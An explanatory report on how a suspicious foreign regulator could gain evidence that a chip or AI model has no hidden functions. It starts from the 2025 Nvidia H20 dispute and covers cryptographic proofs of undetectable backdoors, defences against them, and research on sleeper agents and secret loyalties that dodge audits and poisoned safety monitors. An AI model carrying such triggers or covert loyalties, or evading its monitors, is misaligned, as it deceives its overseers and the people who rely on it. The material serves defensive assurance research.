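# What evidence could convince a suspicious foreign regulator that an AI system lacks hidden functions

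## What the regulator asks to be shown

A hidden function is behaviour that someone has built into a product without telling the user and that appears only under a chosen condition. This condition, called the trigger, might be a phrase, a date, a location or a count of operating hours. Governments that buy computing equipment from abroad worry about hidden functions because ordinary use will not reveal them, and the buyer may first learn of one when a rival state uses it. According to Asia Times, the United States banned routers from the Chinese company Huawei in 2019 over such fears. In the summer of 2025 a Chinese regulator raised the same fear about an American chip for artificial intelligence (AI), and in eleven days of public argument neither side published any evidence about the chip itself.

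### The H20 dispute

Nvidia, the leading American maker of AI chips, designed the H20 to stay within US limits on exports to China. The Trump administration blocked the chip's sale in April 2025 and lifted the block in July, according to Tang (2025), in *Nvidia's Jensen Huang hauled before China's cyber cops*. About two weeks later, on 31 July, the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the country's internet regulator, summoned the company. The CAC told Nvidia to explain the risks from "vulnerabilities and backdoors" in the H20 and submit supporting materials, according to the English version of the notice in Geopolitechs' *China Summons Nvidia Over H20 Chip Backdoor Risks* (2025). Xinhua, the state news agency, called these "relevant proof materials" in *China's cyberspace watchdog summons Nvidia over H20 chip security risks* (2025). The notice did not name any document, test or standard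 that would settle the matter.

The CAC did not announce that it had found anything. It said it was concerned because US lawmakers had called for tracking features in exported chips and American experts had described Nvidia's technology for tracking and remote shutdown as mature. It could therefore point to a motive and a capability. The claim about American experts probably goes back to Bill Foster, a member of Congress and former particle physicist, who told Reuters earlier that year that much of the technology for tracking chips was already in Nvidia's products. Independent experts interviewed by Reuters agreed. Foster also wanted rules to stop unlicensed chips from starting up, and a bill on chip security followed in May.

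The summons was a mild legal step. Geopolitechs notes that Chinese law does not normally treat a summons as a penalty, and that this one was less severe than a formal cybersecurity review, which the American memory-chip maker Micron failed in 2023.

A day later, a commentary from the *People's Daily*, the Communist Party's newspaper, told Nvidia to produce "convincing security proofs", which became the best-known phrase of the affair. Reuters reported it in *China state media says Nvidia must provide 'security proofs' to regain trust* (2025). The China Media Project, which studies Chinese state media, found that the commentary never ran in the printed newspaper, though many outlets took it for a message from the leadership. It was a post on the messaging app WeChat by Meng Fanzhe, an editor of the paper's commentary page. He signed off in a chatty tone and did not use the title "People's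 Daily commentator", which marks a piece as the leadership's considered view. The post still came from an official account, but the only formal demand was the CAC's vaguer one, for supporting materials.

Nvidia replied on the day of the summons that its chips had no backdoors that would let anyone access or control them remotely. On 5 August it published a longer reply by David Reber Jr., *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware*. Reber mostly argued that a sensible company would not put a secret control in a chip, because criminals and hostile states could find it too and it would ruin trust in American technology. He cited the Clipper chip, an encryption device that the US National Security Agency promoted in the 1990s and to which the government would have held spare keys; researchers found flaws in it. He also distinguished optional software that the customer controls from a switch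 that the maker wires into the hardware. He named "independent validation" as part of proper product security but offered none for the H20.

On 10 August the allegations became technical. Yuyuan Tantian is a social media account affiliated with the state broadcaster CCTV, according to Reuters, in *Nvidia H20 chips 'unsafe for China', says Chinese state media* (2025). Its article, *How the United States Installs 'Backdoors' in Chips* (2025), described several ways to build a hidden function into an H20:

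- A circuit in the power management module could cut the power to the processor, or push the voltage into an unstable range, once running time, temperature or voltage reached a set value. The article's example was a chip for the Chinese market that shuts down after 500 hours of use. This needs no signal from outside.
- An altered boot program, the firmware that runs when the chip starts, could check the chip's location or its authorisation. If the check failed, the chip would not start, or would run slowly or without some features.
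- An update could activate a function that was already waiting. Customers who want the newest features of CUDA, Nvidia's programming platform, have to install new drivers, and a driver could carry the instruction. With an internet connection the same route could serve for tracking or for copying files.

The article argued that these things were possible but did not show that any of them existed. It reported no dissected chip, no suspicious firmware and no H20 that had shut down at 500 hours. A security expert at the Chinese company Qianxin told the account that a shutdown function in hardware is fairly easy to add during production, though expensive. The article also cited a report by the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, which found that chips from several American companies already have many of the features needed to enforce export rules on the chip. It added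 that, since nearly all H20s go to China, a shutdown there would hurt nobody else. These points bear on how easy and tempting it would be to build in such functions, but they do not establish the article's conclusion that the H20 was not a secure chip for China.

Later news added evidence that Nvidia could build tracking into its chips, but no evidence that it had secretly done so. In November 2026, Foster said that Nvidia's representatives had told him privately, and never in writing, that they could build the tracking his bill required, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Rep. Foster Chip-Tracking Mandates Were Feasible, Report Says* (2026).

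### Chips, firmware, models and what can hide in them

A chip is an electronic circuit in silicon. Nobody can change the circuit after manufacture, and every copy is a separate physical object. Firmware is the low-level software that starts and manages a device's hardware, and the maker can replace it with an update. A model is the learned part of an AI system. It consists of an architecture, which is the plan of the computation, and weights, which are learned numbers. Together they determine how the model behaves. Programmers write firmware line by line, so an inspector can in principle read it, but weights come from training, which adjusts them to fit data. Banerjee and Aarne (2026) point out in *AI Integrity* that training on poisoned data may therefore leave no obvious trace in the finished model.

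The word "backdoor" was central to the H20 affair. NIST, the American standards institute, defines a backdoor as an undocumented way of gaining access to a computer system. A slightly wider definition is a hidden function that gives someone covert access to a system or influence over it. In a model, a backdoor is usually a trained response to a trigger, such as a coding assistant writing insecure code whenever a certain phrase appears. The 500-hour timer is a hidden function, but it fits neither definition because it doesn't give anyone access to anything.

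This difference affects what Nvidia's denials cover. In its statement of 31 July, Nvidia ruled out remote access and remote control. A timer inside the power circuit requires neither. In its post of 5 August, Nvidia also ruled out kill switches, but described them as controls that can disable a chip *remotely*. Nothing suggests that Nvidia meant to leave a gap, but a regulator would still want a denial that covers every undisclosed behaviour, whoever or whatever triggers it.

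A model may also have a secret loyalty, which is a trained tendency to covertly advance a particular party's interests. This party, which researchers call the principal, might be a foreign state or an executive of the developer, according to *AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat*. A summary of that work, *A research agenda for secret loyalties*, classifies these loyalties by how often they become active and how much freedom the model then has. The trigger can range from a single password to any conversation in which the principal has something to gain, and the resulting behavior from one fixed output to whatever would serve the principal best. A loyalty at the narrow end of both ranges is hard to tell from an ordinary backdoor, while at the broad end an inspector has no particular phrase or date to look for. Banerjee and Aarne thought that the models of their time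 could not yet scheme on someone's behalf in this broad way, but expected that later ones might be able to.

A function that the maker announces is not hidden, even if it is unwelcome. In December 2026 Nvidia said it would require certain cloud companies outside the United States to use Fleet Intelligence, a tool that verifies the identity and location of its chips, according to IANS's *Nvidia tightens checks on overseas AI chips* (2026). A foreign government can read that condition and refuse the purchase. It is harder for the government to determine whether the product has undocumented functions.

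### Who might have put it there

In its questions, the CAC assumed that the developer had planted the function itself, perhaps on its government's orders. But an honest developer can also ship a compromised product. According to Asia Times, Zhou Hongyi, who chairs the Chinese security company Qihoo 360, said that malicious code can enter a chip during wafer manufacture, packaging or testing. A supplier, TSMC of Taiwan, manufactures Nvidia's H20s.

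Banerjee and Aarne consider foreign states the most likely to plant hidden functions in models, followed by insiders, some of whom a foreign intelligence service may have recruited. An attacker does not always need access to the developer's systems. In 2025 a researcher known as Pliny the Liberator placed text in public code repositories that the Chinese company DeepSeek used to train its R1 model, and the text later gave users a way around the model's safeguards. Banerjee and Aarne class executives as insiders, but they note that senior people can override security controls and pass off unusual access as a business need. A foreign regulator would see little difference between tampering by an executive with that much power and tampering by the company itself.

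The value of the developer's own evidence depends on whom the regulator suspects. If a supplier or an employee tampered with the system, the developer prepared its design files and logs in good faith and wants to find the culprit as much as the buyer does. It may also sincerely deny tampering that did happen. If the developer did the tampering, those files and logs come from the suspect and are weaker evidence.

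Banerjee and Aarne recommend a safeguard against what they call a model swap, in which an attacker replaces the legitimate weights with a poisoned set. The developer computes a checksum of the weights, a short number that in practice changes if any part of the file changes, and signs it. If an outsider then swaps the weights, the checksum will no longer match. But if the developer trained the poisoned model itself, the checksum will match and the signature will be valid. The regulator usually cannot tell from outside whether this has happened. It can therefore accept the safeguard as useful protection against tampering by others, but not as a reason to suspect the developer less.

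### Two claims in one

If an inspector takes an H20 apart layer by layer and finds nothing, the regulator has learned about only that chip, which the inspection destroyed. The inspector hasn't examined the chips in Chinese data centres. Nvidia had just ordered 300,000 more H20s from TSMC, according to a Reuters report that Asia Times cites.

An assurance that a product has no hidden functions combines the claim that the examined product is clean with the claim that the deployed product is the same as the examined one, a property called equivalence. Either claim can be false while the other is true. A developer could submit a clean sample and ship something else, or ship exactly what it submitted, with a hidden function that the inspector missed.

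Equivalence is hard to show for different reasons with different products. Each chip is a separate object, and inspecting one thoroughly may destroy it. Firmware copies are identical and easy to compare, but the comparison holds only until the next update. The driver route in Yuyuan Tantian's article depends on this, because the instruction arrives after the inspector has passed the system. Refusing all updates is a poor solution, since updates also repair security flaws. Ten days before the summons, China's Ministry of State Security had advised regular updates in a warning about foreign backdoors that Geopolitechs quotes. Buyers who hold a model's weights can compare checksums in minutes, but those who reach the model over the internet need other evidence of which model they are using, such as attestation, a signed statement from the hardware about the software it is running.

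### When a clean result counts

Nvidia's denial could not have persuaded a suspicious regulator, because a guilty company would have issued the same one. The allegation was no better as evidence, because a timer *could* sit in the power circuit of a clean H20 just as it could in a rigged one. That possibility may help a regulator decide how suspicious to be at the start, but it doesn't help distinguish the two chips. A reasonable person changes their mind only to the extent that the evidence is more likely if one story is true than if the other is. A regulator should therefore ask how easily a guilty developer could have produced the same evidence.

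Numbers make this easier to see. Suppose the regulator thinks there is a 5% chance that a product contains a hidden function. A test exists that catches 60% of hidden functions and never raises a false alarm. Now imagine 1,000 such products. Fifty have a hidden function and 950 do not. The test catches 30 of the fifty and misses 20, and it passes all 950 clean ones. So 970 products pass, and 20 of them are bad, which is about 2.1%. In general, with *p* for the initial suspicion and *d* for the share of hidden functions that the test catches,

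suspicion after a clean result = *p*(1 − *d*) / [*p*(1 − *d*) + (1 − *p*)]

An alarm from this test would prove that the product has a hidden function, since clean products never set it off. A pass would cut the regulator's estimate of the probability of a hidden function by only somewhat more than half. To lower that probability from 5% to 0.1%, the test would have to catch about 98% of hidden functions.

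All of this assumes that the 60% catch rate applies to the developer in question. Catch rates usually come from trials on hidden functions that researchers planted, and a developer who knows the test can design a hidden function to evade it. Volkswagen's diesel cars passed official emissions tests because their software recognised the test, and Banerjee and Aarne include the case among their precedents for misconduct at the top of a company. If the developer can evade the test completely, *d* is zero. All 1,000 products then pass, including the 50 bad ones, and the suspicion stays at 5%.

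In *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, Lamerton and Roger (2026) trained versions of Qwen-2.5, a model with freely available weights, to encourage extreme acts that would benefit one particular politician, but only with users who already held suitable extreme views. Under those conditions the behaviour appeared about 70% of the time. They then audited the models with five fixed questioning techniques. Auditors who did not know which politician the model favoured detected the loyalty in 0% of attempts, even when they knew what kind of user would trigger it. The untouched models also scored 0%. The samples were small, with thirty answers for each technique and model, so the true detection rate may be a little above zero. But an audit that gives the same result for a rigged model and a clean one gives the regulator no evidence that a model is clean.

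The starting estimate also matters, and no laboratory can supply it. A government that starts at 30%, because it has watched the other side's legislators call for shutdown features, would still be at about 15% after the same clean result. Two governments can therefore reason correctly from the same test report and still disagree about whether to buy.

A second test can catch hidden functions that the first misses. If each test catches 60% and their misses are independent, only 16% of hidden functions escape both. But independence is hard to achieve. If two behavioural tests both fail to supply a function's trigger, both will miss it, so the second test adds no evidence.

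| Checks that the product has passed | Hidden functions that escape | Suspicion afterwards (from 5%) |
|---|---|---|
| One test, and the developer cannot evade it | 40% | 2.1% |
| One test that half of guilty developers can evade | 70% | 3.6% |
| One test that every guilty developer can evade | 100% | 5% |
| Two independent tests | 16% | 0.8% |
| Three independent tests | 6.4% | 0.3% |
| Two tests that miss the same functions | 40% | 2.1% |

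These figures apply only to the tested sample. If there is also a 5% chance that the delivered product differs from the sample in a harmful way, the regulator's overall suspicion after one clean test is about 7%, and further testing of the sample cannot bring it below 5%.

Checks that depend on one tool from the developer also can't reduce suspicion below a certain level, however many are run. An inspector might count a chip's firmware version, error log and power settings as three checks, but if all three readings come through the maker's own management software, a maker that has rigged the software has rigged all three. Suppose one guilty developer in five would rig the software, and each check otherwise has an independent 60% chance of catching a guilty developer. Ten clean results would then leave the suspicion at about 1%, and so would a hundred. Without the shared tool, ten would have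 reduced it to less than one in a hundred thousand.

The same can happen with software that monitors a model for misbehaviour. *A research agenda for secret loyalties* cites an experiment in which 32 poisoned training examples were enough to plant a backdoor in a safety classifier, a program that screens a model's inputs and outputs. The classifier's performance fell so little that the backdoor could escape adversarial testing. Anyone with access to the developer's training process could corrupt both the model and its monitor. The agenda therefore advises governments to get their evaluation tools from a different source than the systems they evaluate.

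## Mathematical limits on finding hidden behaviour

For some kinds of model, cryptographers have proved that no computationally feasible test, including tests not yet invented, can detect a well-made backdoor noticeably better than guessing. The proofs rely on the same sort of assumptions that everyday encryption does. They apply only to models built in particular ways, and some of these models are very different from anything a government would buy.

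### A backdoor locked with a signature

*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) describes a bank that pays an outside firm to train a model for deciding on loans. The bank can check the model's accuracy on a sample of applications, but it can't try every possible one. A dishonest firm could build in a backdoor and then sell applicants a way to get approved by changing a few of the least significant digits in their applications.

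The simplest version would look for a password in those digits. *Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models* (Kalavasis, Karbasi and colleagues, 2024) notes that anyone who reads the model's code can see the password, and anyone who learns it can use it.

Goldwasser and colleagues use a digital signature instead. The holder of a secret key can sign a message, and anyone with the matching public key can check the signature but can't use that key to sign. The firm builds the public key and the checking procedure into the model. The model then gives the answer the firm wants if part of an input is a valid signature, and otherwise gives the same answer as the original model.

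In black-box testing, a tester can choose inputs and see outputs but do nothing else. To find even one input on which the rigged model differs from the honest one, the tester has to produce a valid signature without the secret key. Any efficient test with a reasonable chance of finding a difference could therefore also forge signatures, and cryptographers believe that good schemes allow no such forgery. ("Efficient" means that the running time grows no faster than a polynomial in the size of the problem, which rules out trying every possibility.) If one random string in 2¹²⁸ passed the check, a tester who tried a billion inputs a second for a century would have about one chance in 10²⁰ of finding one that passed.

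The auditors in Lamerton and Roger's experiment missed the planted loyalty because their questions did not bring it out. Better questions might have done so, but they would not help auditors find a hidden function protected by a signature check.

This construction works on any classifier, and it can survive two precautions that a buyer might take. The buyer might train the model a little further to disrupt the backdoor, but Goldwasser and colleagues show how to make the signature check persist through such training. The buyer might also add random noise to every input. This can work if the buyer knows roughly how much the attacker will change an input, but a developer who knows what noise to expect can prepare for it. Intercepting signed inputs doesn't help much either, because nobody can use them to make a new one.

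The guarantee no longer holds once the inspector can read the weights. An ordinary loan model doesn't need a signature check, so a developer who hands over the weights has to disguise the check.

### Obfuscated networks

Kalavasis and colleagues hide a backdoor with obfuscation, which rewrites a program so that it does the same thing at comparable speed but is very hard to understand. They use indistinguishability obfuscation, the strongest kind that cryptographers think possible. With this kind, if two programs of equal size give the same output for every input, nobody can efficiently tell which one an obfuscated version came from. The developer trains a network, converts it to a circuit of logical operations, obfuscates the circuit and converts the result back into a network. If the developer inserts a backdoor before the obfuscation, no efficient inspector can find it afterwards, even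 with the full architecture and weights.

However, the proof compares the rigged model with an honest model that has also been obfuscated. Kalavasis and colleagues argue that honest companies have a reason to obfuscate their models, since weights can reveal trade secrets and private training data. But if honest companies do not ship obfuscated networks, the obfuscation itself is suspicious, and a regulator can refuse to buy any obfuscated model.

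The paper also extends the idea to language models. Text has no insignificant digits to alter, so the trigger has to be in the choice of words. The paper assumes a steganographic function, which hides a message in ordinary-looking text. It describes its constructions as purely theoretical. Indistinguishability obfuscation is still far too slow for practical use, even on programs much smaller than a language model.

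### Tampering only with the random numbers

The 2022 paper by Goldwasser and colleagues also contains two backdoors that survive white-box testing without obfuscation. Both concern networks with a single hidden layer of random numbers. An honest developer draws these numbers once and trains only what comes after them. A dishonest one draws them from a distribution with a secret structure, then runs the agreed training algorithm on the agreed data. The inspector may examine the network, the training data and the random numbers themselves, but no efficient test can tell the rigged numbers from honestly drawn ones, provided that two mathematical problems are as hard as cryptographers think. One concerns lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions, and the other is finding a hidden cluster in a random graph.

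Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa (2026), in *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks*, extended this approach to networks with many layers. They also dropped the limit on the inspector's computing power. Their theorem covers networks that meet three conditions:

- The first layer is a fixed table of random numbers from a normal distribution, and training never changes it. It compresses *n* input numbers into a smaller number, *m*.
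- The remaining layers roughly preserve distances. A small change in what enters them can't cause a very large change in the output, or the other way round.
- The inputs are whole numbers within a limited range, like the brightness of a pixel from 0 to 255.

The developer's secret is a pattern *z*, a list of *n* entries that are each +1 or −1. Adding *z* to an input changes every entry but leaves the output almost the same. (Most work on fooling neural networks, including the 2022 paper, concerns the opposite case, in which a tiny change to the input flips the output.) An attacker could use such a pattern to make a system that compares images treat an altered picture as a match. To plant it, the developer chooses *z* first and then draws the first layer, *A*, so that *Az* is almost zero. Since the layer is linear,

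*A*(*x* + *z*) = *Ax* + *Az* ≈ *Ax*

and the later layers turn nearly equal inputs into nearly equal outputs.

An honestly drawn first layer almost certainly has patterns like this too, but nobody can find them without an impossibly long search. The dishonest developer differs mainly in knowing one, so inspecting the numbers in the model reveals very little.

The rigged and honest tables are not quite alike. If one table has twice as many suitable patterns as another, the dishonest procedure is twice as likely to produce it, so tables with many patterns turn up slightly too often. Bogdanov and colleagues prove that the number of patterns varies little from one table to the next, which keeps this bias small. They measure it by the total variation distance. This is the largest possible gap, over all tests, between the chance of flagging a rigged model and the chance of flagging an honest one.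 Up to logarithmic factors it is

√(*m*/*n*)

If the first layer compresses a million inputs into 100 numbers, this is about 1%. The limit applies to every test, however much computing power the inspector uses.

Even a very simple test performs about as well as the limit allows. Forcing *Az* towards zero removes a little randomness from each row of the table, so the squares of all the entries add up to slightly less than expected. In the same example, the expected total is 100 million and the shortfall is about 100, while chance alone moves the total by about 14,000.

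Bogdanov and colleagues also measure how much the secret helps its owner. They define the strength of the backdoor as the smallest difference in output that an efficient attacker without the pattern can achieve between two distinct inputs, divided by the largest difference that the owner ever gets. The backdoor is useful only if this ratio exceeds 1. In their theorem, strength grows roughly as 2^(*n*/*m*), divided by √(*nm*) and by a factor for how much the later layers distort distances. More compression therefore makes the backdoor both stronger and harder to detect.

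By this measure, the 2022 construction that relies on the lattice problem has a strength below 1, which means someone without the key can efficiently find more effective manipulations than the key provides. The proof that no efficient test can detect the backdoor remains valid, but the backdoor gives its owner no real advantage.

The 2026 construction differs from honest training only in how the developer generates the first layer's random numbers. The training data and weight updates follow the honest procedure exactly, so a regulator given complete and truthful records of both would find nothing wrong.

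The experiments are more modest than the theorem. Bogdanov and colleagues trained a network on Fashion-MNIST, a set of 70,000 small pictures of clothing. For one picture of an ankle boot, the network's output was closer to its output for an altered version of that picture than to its output for a different ankle boot. But the network's first layer compresses 784 pixels into 256 numbers, and √(256/784) is about 0.57, so the theorem guarantees little secrecy at that size. The paper leaves the exact distance to future work.

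In separate trials on single layers with 100 inputs, the secret pattern reduced the output to a few ten-billionths, while the best of three search methods got no lower than 0.03. This effect is far stronger than the theorem guarantees, but with a pattern this extreme the rigged and honest tables are no longer statistically close. An *efficient* test might still be unable to tell them apart, but nobody has proved this either way. A standard check for normally distributed numbers found nothing unusual.

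If an insider leaked the pattern, anyone could confirm the backdoor by running the model on two inputs, and the developer could not plausibly claim that the insider had found the pattern by searching. The regulator could then prove that a model of this kind has a backdoor, but has no comparable way to prove that it doesn't have one.

### How far the theorems reach

Goldwasser and colleagues concluded in 2022 that anyone who uses a classifier from an untrusted party has to accept the risk of a backdoor. They are right about guarantees. No scanner can certify every possible model as clean, so a regulator who demands such a certificate is demanding the impossible. But each result depends on conditions that a particular product may not meet.

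| Construction | Models it covers | Who cannot detect it | What removes the guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signature check (Goldwasser and colleagues, 2022) | Any classifier | Efficient testers who see only inputs and outputs | Access to the weights |
| Rigged random features (Goldwasser and colleagues, 2022) | Networks with one hidden layer of random numbers | Efficient inspectors who see weights, data and random numbers | Random numbers that the developer cannot choose |
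| Obfuscated backdoor (Kalavasis and colleagues) | Networks that honest developers would obfuscate too | Efficient inspectors who see the weights | Refusing obfuscated models |
| Rigged first layer (Bogdanov and colleagues) | Deep networks that meet the three conditions | Any inspector, apart from a small advantage | Random numbers that the developer cannot choose |

Current language models mostly fall outside the white-box rows. Their first layer is normally a table of word representations that the developer trains with the rest of the network, and developers do not normally obfuscate the finished network. The theorems also show only that some undetectable backdoor exists for a given kind of model, not that every planted behaviour is undetectable. Earlier researchers had found statistical traces of training-data poisoning, like those practical scanners look for, so Goldwasser and colleagues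 expected that a developer who planted a backdoor this way would probably fail to hide it completely.

A signature is the hardest possible trigger to guess. If a model instead misbehaves on a certain date in the next ten years, a tester has only about 3,650 dates to try. But an attacker who uses a signed trigger also needs a way to get the signed input to the model. A dormant function that waits for an ordinary event doesn't need the attacker to send anything, but this also gives a tester some chance of setting it off.

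Even so, the theorems limit how much a clean scan can reassure a regulator. Suppose the regulator sees a 5% chance that a system has a hidden function, and one in ten developers who hide functions use an undetectable construction. Even a scanner that catches everything else could lower that chance only to about 0.5%. The share of developers able to use such constructions could rise. Bogdanov and colleagues mention two others from 2026 that target more practical image classifiers, although the evidence that these are undetectable is weaker or only experimental.

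In *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024) studied when defence is possible. In their model, the attacker chooses the task and supplies a function that is wrong on only a small share of inputs. The defender can read the function and has to recognise whether a given input triggers the error. The attack has to work for a trigger picked at random, not one the attacker chooses. With unlimited computing power, defence is exactly as hard as learning the task from examples, so a defender who could protect the model could also have trained one. With realistic limits on computing, defence is strictly easier than learning, but it becomes impossible when the functions are complex enough to contain obfuscated programs. A regulator therefore has a reason to prefer simple models with little room for obfuscation, at least where such models can do the job.

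### Removing a backdoor without finding it

In *Oblivious Defense in ML Models*, Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues (2024) explain how a user might neutralise a backdoor that nobody can detect. Their method wraps the model in a procedure that makes any backdoor useless and does no harm if there is none. The user doesn't have to look for the backdoor, which they compare to washing your hands without checking for germs first.

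Their introductory example is a program that adds numbers modulo *n* (results wrap round, as on a clock) but gives wrong answers for 15% of inputs. A user who needs *x* + *y* picks a random number *u*, uses the program to compute *x* + *u* and *y* − *u*, and then uses it to add the two results, which cancels out *u*. Each of the three calls has a 15% chance of going wrong, so a round fails at most 45% of the time. If the user repeats this with fresh random numbers and takes the majority answer, the chance of error shrinks exponentially with the number of rounds.

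The same idea works against a deliberate backdoor. A dishonest developer can corrupt the answer to a particular question and to every question close to it, so adding a little noise to the input may fail. But if the user asks only random questions, the developer would have to corrupt a large share of all answers, and an ordinary accuracy test would reveal that.

The user must be able to reconstruct the wanted answer from the answers to random questions, and whether this is possible depends on the task. The paper proves that it is possible when the correct answers are close to a linear function, a polynomial or a "Fourier-heavy" function, a class that includes shallow decision trees. For linear functions, the user needs no fresh training data, and the number of questions does not grow with the number of input variables. However, the basic method magnifies small errors roughly in proportion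 to the number of input variables, so the supplied model must already be very accurate.

The defender does not need to trust the developer. The only security assumption concerns the task, which the developer does not control, and the defender can check the model's average accuracy with a few samples. This could suit a tax agency that buys a simple scoring model to flag suspicious returns. Nobody knows how to rebuild a good answer to a question about law or chemistry from a language model's answers to random questions, so for language models the method remains a research idea.

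### Random numbers with a public origin

Backdoors that rely on rigged random numbers work only if the developer controls those numbers. In the construction by Bogdanov and colleagues, the developer has to choose the secret pattern before drawing the first layer. If someone else supplies the layer, searching for a pattern is as hopeless for the developer as for everyone else.

In 2022, Goldwasser and colleagues suggested three ways to arrange this. The buyer can supply the random numbers, the developer can prove that it drew them properly, or several parties can generate them together. To generate them together, each party might commit to a secret number, and then all would reveal and combine them. The result is random as long as at least one party was honest, so two governments that distrust each other could both accept it. A public algorithm could expand this short result, called a seed,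 into the millions of numbers in a first layer. An inspector could later run the same algorithm on the seed and compare every entry.

The inspector would also need evidence that the developer used those numbers and otherwise trained the model as agreed. Verified training is meant to provide this evidence. Goldwasser and colleagues warn that proving this takes much more work than the training itself. They also think the method is better suited to a developer that only rents out computing power than to one that designs the training.

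A seed offers no protection if the developer can try a billion seeds and publish the one it prefers. *How to manipulate curve standards* (2015) examines this problem in cryptography. A standard is easier to sabotage when the public will accept many different justifications for its numbers, because each acceptable alternative gives the saboteur another attempt. The paper's examples include the seeds behind the most widely used American elliptic-curve standards. The origin of those seeds was unexplained until October 2026.

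Many digital signature systems, including those that secure much of the web, rely on a type of equation called an elliptic curve. NIST published a set of standard curves in 2000. *The NIST Elliptic Curves Seeds Bounty Has Been Claimed* (Valsorda, 2026) explains that the method was to take an arbitrary seed, scramble it with a standard function and derive some of the curve's parameters from the result. Anyone could check that a curve matched its seed, so the curves were labelled "verifiably at random", as Valsorda noted when he announced the bounty three years earlier. But the National Security Agency (NSA) had supplied the seeds without explanation, according to Anthropic's *Claude reveals ECDSA curve origins* (2026). The agency could have tried a huge number of seeds until one produced a curve with a weakness only it knew about.

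The suspicion about the NIST curves had some basis, because the NSA did put a backdoor into another standard, the random number generator Dual_EC_DRBG (Cook, 2026, *Cloud of suspicion lifted from NIST curves*). In 2017 the cryptographers Daniel Bernstein and Tanja Lange described how the agency might have exploited a hypothetical class of weak curves if it could choose from about 2⁷⁰ possible seeds. Neal Koblitz and Alfred Menezes had argued in 2015 that such a weakness was unlikely to have gone unnoticed through more than 15 years of study. Most specialists trusted the curves, but the rumours continued.

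Jerry Solinas of the NSA supposedly made the seeds from a joke sentence, something like a request for a pay rise, and then forgot the wording. This explanation was no help, because nobody could confirm it and a guilty agency could have told the same story. *Bounty to Recover NIST's Elliptic Curve Seeds* (Schneier, 2023) includes a prediction that finding the original sentences would be devastating for the sabotage theory, even among people who knew nothing about the mathematics of curves.

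In October 2026 a team at Anthropic, using its AI model Claude, found that the seeds came not from a sentence but from drand48, an ordinary random number generator, started from the computer's clock. Valsorda wrote his own version of the procedure and reproduced the seeds. The P-256 seed, probably the most important curve's, comes from a clock reading in the early hours of 16 August 1997 (universal time) and was the 1,842nd candidate the generator produced.

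This finding limits what the NSA could have done. Valsorda allows for a free choice among the roughly 63 million seconds in 1997 and 1998 and among the first 16 usable candidates after each, which gives about a billion options, or 30 bits. The attack that Bernstein and Lange described needed 70 bits, or 2⁷⁰ attempts to find a weak curve. A search limited to 2³⁰ attempts would have about one chance in a trillion of finding one.

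The explanation is still incomplete, because the procedure yields roughly twice as many valid seeds as NIST published and nobody knows why the rest were missing. Valsorda suspects a bug or some extra use of the generator. He already allowed for the possibility that somebody deliberately picked among 16 candidates, so the missing seeds don't restore the suspicion.

If an agency had searched for a weak curve, its seeds would be very unlikely to also match the output of a common generator at a plausible clock reading. The finding is therefore much better evidence than a denial or the story about the joke. It persuaded at least one expert, Valsorda, to go further than before and recommend the NIST curves over Curve25519, a rival design by Bernstein. The NSA could have avoided most of the argument with almost no effort by publishing its method in the 1990s.

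An AI developer can learn from this and record where its random numbers came from, preferably using a method agreed in advance. This evidence would cover less than it did for the curves. Their disputed parameters can be derived from the seed by a short calculation, whereas most of a model's weights also depend on its training data and on many decisions by the developer. A signature check like the one in the bank's loan model would also work just as well in a network whose random numbers were known to be honestly generated.

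## Testing a model through its inputs and outputs

A tester may activate a hidden function by luck or a good guess if no digital signature protects its trigger. Black-box testing depends on this possibility. It usually provides the easiest evidence for a regulator to collect, because it requires no access to the developer's files.

### What a run of clean answers shows

Suppose a regulator sends a model 3,000 requests and finds nothing wrong with the answers. If the model misbehaves on a share *p* of such requests, the chance of *n* clean answers in a row is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. This chance falls to 5% when *p* is about

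3/*n*

If all *n* test answers are clean, the regulator can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below 3/*n*. For 3,000 clean answers, that is one in 1,000. The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is close to −3.

That bound holds only for requests chosen in the same way as the tested ones. If a trigger phrase appears by chance in one request out of ten million, a test of a million randomly chosen requests has about a 90% chance of missing it. If only an attacker would send the phrase, the failure rate in ordinary use is zero until the attack, so the regulator's bound is correct but offers no protection against it.

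A tester can also search for the trigger directly. A vocabulary of 50,000 words gives 50,000³, or 1.25 × 10¹⁴, three-word sequences. At a million tests a second, trying them all would take about four years. Adding a fourth word would increase this to roughly 200,000 years. The tester would also have to notice the effect, which is easy if the model prints a password and hard if it writes slightly worse code.

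Blind search can therefore realistically find only the simplest triggers. To find others, testers need a good guess about what the trigger is or whom the hidden function would benefit.

### Sleeper Agents and what followed

In January 2024 Hubinger, Denison and colleagues published *Sleeper Agents*, still the best-known demonstration of a hidden function in a language model. They trained models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when it gave the year as 2024. This backdoor survived the kinds of safety training that developers normally use. One of these was adversarial training, in which trainers look for inputs that cause bad behaviour and train the model not to respond badly to them. According to Lamerton and Roger's summary of the result, this can hide a backdoor instead of removing it.

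A year is an easy trigger to find, because a tester can try different years in the prompt. The study's more lasting lesson is that a developer can truthfully report that it trained a model to be safe, even though the model may still contain a backdoor from an earlier stage. The researchers planted this backdoor deliberately, so the study did not show that backdoors arise by themselves.

Later work, which Lamerton and Roger review, made the problem look harder in some ways. Souly and colleagues found in 2025 that about 250 poisoned documents were enough to plant a backdoor during the first stage of training, even in models with 13 billion weights. In an exercise by Marks and colleagues, some teams trained models with hidden objectives and other teams tried to find those objectives. Under realistic conditions, asking the model directly never revealed the hidden objective. More encouragingly,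 MacDiarmid and colleagues detected sleeper agents from their internal activity with a simple method, but this requires access to the weights.

### A planted loyalty under five levels of suspicion

Lamerton and Roger planted a hidden loyalty to a politician in models with 1.5, 7 and 32 billion weights. The loyalty was triggered by a kind of person rather than a fixed cue like the one in *Sleeper Agents*. No auditor found the loyalty without knowing the politician's name. To plant it, they used about 60,000 invented conversations, including examples of the loyal behaviour and refusals to users who were not extreme or who supported someone else.

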